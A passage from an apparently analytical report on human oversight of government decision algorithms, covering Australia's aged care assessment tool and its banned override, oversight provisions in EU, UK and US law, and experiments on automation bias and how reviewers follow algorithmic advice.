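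The argument that officials rarely change results because doing so takes extra work is strongest in Poland, where the rules made changes difficult and staff disliked the results. Even there, nobody has separated the effect of the rules from the effect of having many clients waiting.

A simple lack of training is a poor explanation for why Spanish police rarely change the rating, because The Star reports that they are taught to overrule it when the evidence calls for it. They may still have had too little practice in recognising when it does. The extra work could also discourage them from raising a rating, since a higher one obliges the same police force to do more to protect the woman.

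The effect of fear of blame is especially hard to identify in Spain because it could push officers either way. An officer who dreads being responsible for a death should raise more ratings, but one who accepts a low rating can say afterwards that the software produced it, much as Albright thinks Kentucky's judges could point to the legislature's recommendation. Researchers could look at what officers do after a killing in their own district. If officers start raising ratings they would have accepted a month earlier, they are probably afraid of missing the next case. If nothing changes, they may feel that the software's rating protects them from blame, or they may agree with it.

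Time pressure would be easier to test in all three systems. If staff accept results because they are busy, they should change more of them on quiet days, provided the people they deal with are otherwise similar. The Home Office could also stop requiring a random half of its teams to explain rejections. A specialist could then review a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations from both halves without knowing what the official had chosen. If the exempt teams rejected more recommendations, and the specialist agreed with most of the additional rejections, the requirement had been leading officials to accept recommendations they had good reason to reject.

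## Australian aged care assessors who may not change the result

Staff who assess older Australians for help at home enter what they learn into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and an algorithm turns the answers into one of eight levels of ongoing funding. Unlike the Polish clerks and Spanish police, who could change a computer's result but rarely did, these staff have had to accept the level since 1 November 2025, even if they think it is wrong. Any disagreement is therefore more likely to show up in complaints, reviews and the answers they enter.

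### From the interview to a funding level

An assessor first asks the older person about their health, mobility and circumstances. Officials told a Senate hearing that this can take up to three hours if the person has complex needs, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors do about 24% of assessments by phone.

The tool contains 11 clinically validated questionnaires and tests on matters such as depression, memory and mobility. A person's other answers determine which ones assessors use. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of emails and briefing notes that the department released under freedom of information law, the algorithm then takes into account what the person can do, how well their current help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated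 than that of similar people. Two people who can't shower alone may therefore get different levels if one has a daughter who helps every morning. A separate algorithm decides how urgently each person needs the funding.

Assessors can also type notes, but the algorithm does not use them. The notes help the assessor write a support plan, which sets out the person's goals and the services they will receive. Assessors therefore still have discretion over how to use the money, but not over the amount.

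An official called an assessment delegate then formally approves the level. When Senator David Pocock asked at the hearing what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, a department official, called the delegate "a point of check and balance within the assessment", who makes sure that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. The delegate therefore checks the answers, and the level follows from them. The Dutch grant officers who pressed a button to accept the computer's decision had a similar role, but they were free to reject it.

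### A formula the government does not call AI

The department says it is not aware of anyone using AI to assess aged care needs, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. HelloCare (2025) reports that the department describes the algorithm as a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules.

The description is reasonable but incomplete. In one of the released emails, an official explained that the rules set out only the first two parts of the calculation. The third part, the compounding factors, uses regression equations that are not in the rules. Regression estimates from past cases how much each factor matters, and the department says it built the algorithm on data from more than 22,000 assessments. The tool therefore seems close to Kentucky's bail checklist, which officials also based on a statistical model and then held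 fixed.

Whether a level comes from a table of points or a machine-learning model makes little difference to the discretion of an assessor who has to accept it. The Australian case can't show whether people trust machine learning too much, because the assessor's trust in the tool does not affect the result.

### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool when the department first tried it in 2022, in a small trial with actors playing older people. A three-month national trial followed in April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments.

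The department hired a consultancy, Taylor Fry, to check whether the trial data were good enough to build a classification system. The consultants mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding decisions, and took into account that a person might still make the final decision. They were not asked whether the system would work well enough to do without that person. They thought it prudent to run it for a period before it affected anyone's funding.

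Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. But HelloCare reports that the department's May 2025 guide for assessors still let them accept or adjust the tool's results. In October 2025 the department prepared a new manual for release on the 31st, the day before the new aged care law took effect. An accompanying message told assessors not to use the override to change someone's ongoing home support level, for example from 3 to 4. They could still use it to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care.

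The department says the rules set criteria for each level and do not allow anyone to approve a different one. This explains why assessors lost the power on 1 November, but not why the department had told them in May that they would have it. The Medical Republic asked about the change and did not get an answer. The government also wrote the rules, so the legal restriction is itself government policy.

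The software still has an override button that lets an assessor change one ongoing level to another. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* warns that assessors "must not" do so and that delegates must not approve it. The department planned to monitor use of the button from the first day and raise any misuse with the organisations that employ assessors under contract, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach" at first.

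An assessor who presses the override button despite the ban has to enter a reason, so these overrides would be a useful record of open disagreement. The department has the data to count them, but its officials could not tell the Senate how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm.

Assessors might also use the permitted exceptions to get round the ban. An assessor who thinks level 2 is too low could recommend restorative care, a short-term programme, and choose "other" as the reason. There is no sign that assessors do this for that purpose, but the department could check whether such recommendations have become more common among people with low levels.

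### The case for treating everyone alike

Greg Pugh, another department official, told the Senate that the old system gave assessors so much discretion that people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20–25% of approved home care packages were at level four, the highest, but in some jurisdictions up to 60% were. Pugh also pointed to $4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. The department adds that funding is limited, so an overly generous decision for one person leaves less for others.

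The regional gap is good evidence of inconsistency, even if applicants are frailer in some places. The unspent money is weaker evidence of generosity, because people may also leave it unspent when they can't find a care worker nearby.

A formula applied consistently will underfund everyone whose need it overlooks. Liao explains in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that on 3 June 2026 the government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, because the tool had repeatedly failed to capture how urgently they needed help. Assessors with the power to override the tool could have moved these patients up one at a time, but because assessors had no such power, patients had to wait for the government to create an exception for the whole disease.

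The results also depend on how assessors use the tool. Taylor Fry found that assessors seldom used the cognition tests in the first half of the 2023 trial, until the department reminded them how important the tests were. If one assessor tests a confused man's memory and another does not, the algorithm gets different information about the same man.

Expert commentary in Aged Care Insite warns that each of the 11 validated tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If each test were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all 11 would be right only about 57% of the time (0.95 to the 11th power). The risk is lower for most people because few need all 11 tests. In the trial, assessors used the depression scale and two incontinence scales with fewer than 3% of people. Many errors would also be too small to change the funding level. But the commentary adds that no studies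 have measured how well these assessments predict the services people go on to need, so nobody can say how much the errors matter.

### What the reviews reveal about wrong results

Assessors complained that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), and hundreds of older people reported being downgraded. By June 2026, people who had moved across from the old packages kept their existing funding level if the tool recommended a lower one, but they could still miss out on an increase when their health got worse.

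An older person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department for a review. Liao reports 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, about ten times as many per month as in 2024–25, when there were 170 in total.

The department had finished 606 of these reviews. It changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92. People withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. The outcome of the other 65 is unclear.

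The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either changed or upheld. This can't be the error rate for all assessments, because people are much more likely to ask for a review when they think their level is too low. A changed decision also does not prove that the algorithm was wrong, since the reviewer may have corrected an assessor's mistake or received new medical evidence.

The small number of review requests does not show that the tool is accurate either. The government expects about half a million assessments in 2026, or roughly 290,000 in seven months, so only about one in 300 led to a request. If the tool were wrong in 5% of cases, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would have produced about 14,500 wrong results in that time, and the 132 changed decisions would have corrected fewer than 1% of them. The example shows how few errors a review process can correct when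 it relies on frail people to notice them and write to the department within four weeks.

### Changing the answers when the level is fixed

When critics blamed the algorithm for poor results, the department replied that it relies on assessors to document their advice in the tool first. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, objected that the input might be right and the output "entirely wrong". The department's reply could also unintentionally encourage assessors to go back and change their answers when they think a result is wrong, because it implies that the quality of a result depends on their answers.

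Until June 2026, assessors had little opportunity to change their answers, because the software locked the form once they had finished it. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that since 29 June a delegate has been able to return an assessment so that the assessor can correct or add to the answers. The algorithm then recalculates the level, and the delegate can see both the original and new results. The department told assessment organisations that the aim was to capture all the relevant information. Kathy Eagar, a professor and prominent critic of the tool, called the change "a potential workaround" that saves the department from admitting a problem.

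Both descriptions can be accurate, because the same change of answer can be a correction or a workaround. One question is whether the person can get to places beyond walking distance "without help" or "with some help", or is "completely unable" to. If a man's daughter drives him on her days off and he can't go anywhere on other days, an assessor could reasonably choose "with some help" or "completely unable". If the delegate returns the form and the assessor switches to "completely unable", the tool may award a higher level. The form would not show whether the assessor had thought harder about the question or simply wanted the higher level.

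The change therefore gives staff some discretion over the result, but only through their answers. The department has also given assessors more information about how their answers affect the result. Assessors need this to explain a decision to an older person, but it also helps them work out which answer to change. Both tasks were harder in Poland because the scoring was secret.

There appears to be no public evidence so far that Australian assessors change answers to reach a particular level, but this is only weak evidence that they don't. The Virginia pretrial officer who tried different answers described the habit in a research interview, and no comparable study of Australian assessors seems to exist. Assessors who know the department monitors the override button would also have good reason not to admit doing this.

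The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing could look for such changes in its own records, because its *Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) includes a formal process for amending and resubmitting returned assessments. If delegates returned forms only to fix careless mistakes, the new levels might be lower about as often as higher. If nearly all were higher, delegates would probably be returning the cases they thought the tool had underfunded. Many of the people in those cases might really need more help, so a clinician who had not seen either level would have to reassess a sample of them to check.

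### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into the tool in April 2026. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation and called human oversight essential (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

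In a report published on 26 October, the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, EconoTimes reports. The public could not tell from the available information how an assessor's answers led to a result. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme that demanded money from welfare recipients. One was to offer a way to seek review of automated decisions, explain them in plain language and publish the rules and algorithms behind them. The other was to have a body monitor and audit such decisions.

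The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether it would let outside experts reproduce people's results.

The Ombudsman and the department also disagreed about testing. The department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Data from earlier versions can help build a formula, but they do not show how the final version works when staff have to accept its results.

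According to EconoTimes, the investigation did not determine whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or how many people had received a wrong one. The finding of unreasonable administration therefore concerns safeguards and transparency, not the tool's accuracy.

### An escalation route in place of an override

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations but did not adopt this one, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said there had "always been human oversight" because a person carries out every assessment. But neither the assessor who collects the answers nor the delegate who checks them may change the resulting level.

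Rae also argued that the new system was faster, with a median wait for an assessment of under a month, compared with up to 10 months before. But a median can't be compared with a worst case, and the Australian National Audit Office gives an average wait of 53.5 days in October 2025, just before the change. Banning overrides can't have saved much time anyway, because recording one takes only a few minutes and an assessment may last hours.

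The government has legislated an escalation pathway instead of an override. It is due to start on 11 January 2027. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool can't properly assess someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person will get what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach".

This is narrower than the Ombudsman's proposal, because the assessor has to show that the tool is unsuitable for the person. Someone with ordinary needs and a plainly wrong result might not qualify. It is also unclear how far the alternative approach can depart from the algorithm. In Liao's earlier account of the pathway, assessors could change the system's inputs, but the algorithm still determined the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which supports people using aged care, called the pathway "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including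 on how people could appeal.

The number of staff available to consider these cases may matter as much as the wording. If assessors escalated 1% of half a million assessments a year, the department would have 5,000 cases to decide. It finished 606 reviews in about seven months. If escalated cases also face long waits, assessors may escalate only the most serious ones, as in the model of caseworkers with a limited number of overrides. A low number of escalations would then be a poor measure of how often assessors think the tool is wrong.

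A bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokesperson on aged care, would go further than the pathway. It would let qualified assessors change a result that is wrong in their clinical judgement. Decision notices would have to explain how staff had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed their result was wrong could ask for a new assessment.

Restoring the override might not make decisions more accurate. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the tool when they overrode it. Aged care assessors might do better, since they spend much longer with each person and learn things that the algorithm does not use. But they may find it hard to refuse extra help to someone they have just met, and the department's figures on the old system suggest that some assessors were much more generous than others. Nobody has published a study of whether assessors'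 overrides corrected errors when overrides were still allowed.

The government has announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding levels and priorities, with a report due in the first half of 2027. The reviewers could have several experienced clinicians each assess the same random sample of older people without seeing the algorithm's results. Where the clinicians agreed with one another but not with the algorithm, the algorithm would probably be wrong. If the clinicians often disagreed, the department would have a stronger case for not letting individual assessors decide the funding level.

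## What the law asks of human oversight, and whether people told to oversee do it

Australia's aged care minister argued that human oversight already existed because a person carries out every assessment. That would not be enough under draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, because a decision can still count as automated if people only enter the data. A person needs the authority, information, time and willingness to correct a wrong result. Laws on human oversight deal mostly with authority and information.

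### The power to override in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires companies to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in policing, employment and education. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stop it, and "disregard, override or reverse" a result in any particular situation. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

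Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do. It does not set how long they must spend on a case, and overseers could comply without ever changing a result. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. However, TechDispatch's *Human oversight* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, includes in its list of common wrong assumptions the belief that operators have the authority to decide.

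The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration and border control, presumably where such systems are used most.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

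### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. An agency might hope to avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on each result.

The EU's Court of Justice made that riskier in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency scored how likely people were to repay their debts, and banks used the scores when deciding on loans. The court ruled that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a German court's finding that an insufficient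 score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The EU court also worried that people would otherwise lose rights that apply only to automated decisions, such as the right to an explanation of the logic behind them.

The court therefore looked at how much the score influenced decisions, not only at who formally made them. Poland's job centres might be similar, since clerks there changed fewer than 1% of profiles, but the ruling concerned two separate organisations. The court also set no percentage, and a high acceptance rate can result from careful agreement as well as from rubber-stamping. A test based on acceptance could also miss a strong influence. Kentucky judges rejected most release recommendations, yet those recommendations changed many bail decisions.

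Regulators do enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber had automatically suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low ratings, without adequate human review. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and followed complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber said it would appeal. A violation would be harder to prove if an official opened every file but never changed a decision.

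Article 22 may change. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Under it, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated analysis of a person's characteristics or behaviour. A minister can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful.

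The Act also allows more automation than before. Outside sensitive areas such as health data, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about the decisions and let them comment, contest the outcome and ask for a human to intervene. These rights apply only to solely automated decisions. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London's public sector, points out that human review is therefore both a safeguard and part of the test for whether the rules apply. An agency that convinces a court that its reviewers are meaningfully involved avoids these duties, though other laws may still give people a right to appeal.

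The test is looser for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result, so a decision would fall outside that definition even if an official had the opportunity and never used it.

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (2026) gives the regulator's draft interpretation of the general test. The reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the decision before it affects anyone. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Organisations should also record what the reviewer did. In an example from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a hiring manager weighs up the successful candidate's answers, which is meaningful involvement, but rejects another candidate with a click because of a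 low automated score, which may not be.

The regulator's earlier advice also addressed reviewers' willingness to override. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), reviewers should be confident that they will not be penalised for overriding a system, and organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with it and can't show that they genuinely assessed its results. This approach sensibly treats a high acceptance rate as a reason to look more closely.

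The new interpretation is not settled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes it as a consultation draft that will inform a later statutory code. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In mid-November, its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming". The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) had already acknowledged evidence that organisations were applying meaningful involvement inconsistently.

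### Human review and the "high-impact" label in the United States

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) known as M-25-21, sets extra duties for American federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, train operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also offer people a timely human review and an appeal. They had a year, until early April 2026, to document that they were doing this. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system.

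The memo does not cover software that follows only rules written by people, so it probably would not cover a tool like the Home Office's, which uses fixed business rules, however closely staff followed the results.

The memo presumes that several tools used by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, are high-impact. DHS has avoided that label by arguing that people review the tools' output and that it does not fully rely on that output, according to *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026). Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group.

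That defence is weak because the memo states that AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". It also refers to "a" principal basis, so a decision can have more than one, and a tool can be high-impact even if the agency does not rely on it fully. But under the memo, some tools contribute to a decision without being a principal basis for it, and DHS can argue that this is true of its tools.

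One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower that alerts border agents when it detects what may be a person. DHS says the tower "merely alerts" agents. Froude replies that agents can't watch the whole border, so where they go depends on the alerts. This is convincing, because agents can check an alert by looking but can't review people the tower failed to flag.

Allegheny County screeners' decisions matched the correct scores better than the faulty ones on their screens, so Froude's broader claim that people can't act independently of an output once they have seen it goes too far. It is more useful to ask how often decisions would differ without the tool. When ICE's risk tool stopped recommending release, releases fell by about half even though officers still had the final say, but other parts of the tool also changed. DHS therefore has evidence from one of its own agencies that a tool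 can matter even when a person makes the decision.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, doubts that better definitions of oversight would solve the problem. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

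Green argues first that people can't reliably do what these policies expect. People accept bad advice, reject good advice and are poor at telling the two apart. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many of a facial recognition system's matches to be correct as actually were. Judges often depart from risk tools' recommendations, but mostly in ways that Green considers harmful, such as detaining people the tool recommended releasing.

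The second part of the argument is that oversight rules make flawed tools acceptable. An agency can answer complaints about errors by promising that staff will catch them, then blame the staff when they don't. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin approved the use of risk scores in sentencing partly because judges kept their discretion. That reasoning is much weaker if judges don't use their discretion to correct errors.

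The evidence supports the first claim only in part. Most bail judges in one large city did worse than the tool when they overrode it, as Green would expect. But Green acknowledges that Allegheny's staff caught many errors. The staff could check the score against records they already knew how to read, and the London police, looking at faces in a crowd, were less able to do this. How well people can oversee a tool probably depends heavily on what else they know about the case.

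The second claim holds even if people are capable of oversight, because an agency that has never checked whether its staff catch errors has no grounds for promising that they will.

Green wants to replace this promise with "institutional oversight". An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the planned human oversight works. It could not use a tool that violated rights or was untrustworthy, even with a human in charge. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only after democratic approval.

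Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person may be involved in a decision to treat people with dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down, as well as to correct mistakes. A benefit claimant may value explaining her situation to someone even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't justify using a tool that makes many mistakes.

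Green's alternative has practical problems too. An agency can't easily prove that oversight works before its staff have used the tool, though it could run a limited trial first, as courts in Dane County and Utah did with bail scores. Public review may also fail to produce a useful tool. Pennsylvania's sentencing commission weakened its tool after public hearings, and most of the judges interviewed later did not regularly consult it. Public opposition may have stopped a more harmful version, but the hearings could not show whether judges would use the weaker one.

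The American memo already requires something like Green's first stage, including an assessment by an agency reviewer who did not help develop the system. It does not require public approval.

### Experiments on people who review advice

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people follow an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicts it. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm's prediction than the expert's.

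The researchers say this result shows no evidence of automation bias, but they use the term more narrowly than usual. Someone who trusts every prediction too much, whatever its source, would show no bias in this comparison.

The second experiment, with 904 citizens, also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. It happened with both human and algorithmic advice.

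Selective adherence can make human review a source of discrimination, even when a tool makes the same number of errors about each group. Suppose a tool wrongly predicts poor performance for 100 majority teachers and 100 minority teachers. If reviewers reject 60 of the wrong predictions about majority teachers but only 40 of those about minority teachers, 40 majority teachers and 60 minority teachers still suffer from the tool's mistakes.

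The third experiment repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants, who did not show selective adherence. The experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon‐Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also differ from other citizens in training, or may have been more careful to give an acceptable answer.

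In *Just Like I Thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), 124 Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They were selective in a different way, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Adding an explanation had no detectable effect on their trust, though a sample this small could easily miss a modest one. Like the caseworkers in Douglas County, the officers used the tool mainly to confirm what they already thought. Such officers could reject a faulty recommendation, but a fair system would do little to correct their prejudices.

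In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with help from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated by gender, and others used one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased, although the participants' own biases still affected them. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

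The failure is understandable, because discrimination is hard to see one case at a time. A recommendation to hire a well-qualified man over a well-qualified woman may look reasonable on its own. Someone has to compare hundreds of recommendations to notice that the men are nearly always preferred. The agency should do this, because it can see all the cases. This supports Green's view that individual reviewers can't be the main safeguard.

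The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions marked as AI-generated in a data-labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. The result is consistent with the concern that staff will override AI less often if agencies demand reasons only from those who disagree with it, although labelling data carries far lower stakes than deciding a case.

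No published experiment appears to have required a randomly chosen group of officials to use a tool while leaving others free to choose. The bail trials randomised whether judges saw a score, and the experiments on advice varied its source or content. Participants in the advice experiments also had no backlog to clear and no supervisor tracking their disagreements. Their results are therefore better evidence of whether people can spot bad advice than of whether employees would act on their doubts.

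### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

Agencies could ask staff to write down their own view before they see the tool's result. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this on 199 people, along with making them wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. All three designs were meant to make people think before accepting the advice. Together, they reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation, but participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings.

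The same step can make people too stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing its advice agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion.

If the tool is usually right, staff can do harm by rejecting more of its results, right and wrong alike. In the earlier example, an office that chose 100 of 1,000 results to override, no better than chance, ended with 180 wrong decisions. If recording a view first doubled the rejection rate to 20% for both right and wrong results, staff would correct 20 of the tool's 100 errors but introduce 180 new ones, leaving 260 wrong decisions. The safeguard helps only if it makes staff better at choosing what to reject,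 so an agency should test it on cases with known answers before requiring it.

### Training, second reviewers and planted errors

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) is relevant to the AI Act's provisions on awareness of automation bias and on a second reviewer. The study compared two-person crews with people working alone in an aviation simulation. Training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed a problem that the system had failed to flag. Crews did no better than individuals. The Act requires the two reviewers to verify a match separately, which may work better than watching a screen together.

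People may learn more from experiencing a system's errors than from being warned about them. In a laboratory experiment with 24 participants, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008) exposed some people to the system's rare failures during training. These participants later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. An agency could go further and plant known errors in daily work. Allegheny's software fault introduced errors by accident, which showed that staff compensated better for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. No published trial seems to have tested planted errors as a regular safeguard for caseworkers or judges.

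Planting enough errors to judge one employee would be difficult. If someone catches 16 of 20, the estimated rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 56% to 94%. If a whole office catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. The agency would also have to make sure that a planted error never reached a real family or defendant.

### Reasons, audits and protection for staff

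Requiring officials to give reasons for following a tool, as well as for rejecting it, would make the two choices take similar effort, but no study appears to have tested this on officials. The closest evidence is about accountability. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which people who felt accountable for their decisions examined them more thoroughly and relied less on automation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites similar findings and suggests that they matter for elected judges. But accountability could have the opposite effect if managers reward agreement with the tool, as some of Allegheny's screeners believed theirs did. Requiring written reasons is also unlikely to help staff who have no time to read the file. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* notes that time pressure may increase reliance on decision tools, yet none of the European, British or American rules sets a minimum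 review time or a maximum caseload.

Auditing the outcomes of overrides is better supported as a way to measure decisions than as a way to improve them. Researchers used court outcomes to identify which bail judges improved on the tool. Nobody seems to have tested whether judges or caseworkers make better overrides after learning how earlier ones turned out. Allegheny planned to give its screeners such feedback, which could provide a test if some received it before others. An audit would also need to sample accepted recommendations, because unnoticed errors would be among them.

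Protection for staff who depart from a tool is equally untested, despite the British regulator's advice in 2019. The argument for it is that an official who follows a wrong recommendation can blame the software, while one who overrides a correct recommendation cannot. *Computer Says No* describes a laboratory study which implied that people can shift blame more easily after delegating a task to a machine than to another person. An agency could promise not to discipline staff for a reasoned override that turns out badly, but staff would probably not rely on that promise until they saw how the agency treated the first colleague who did.
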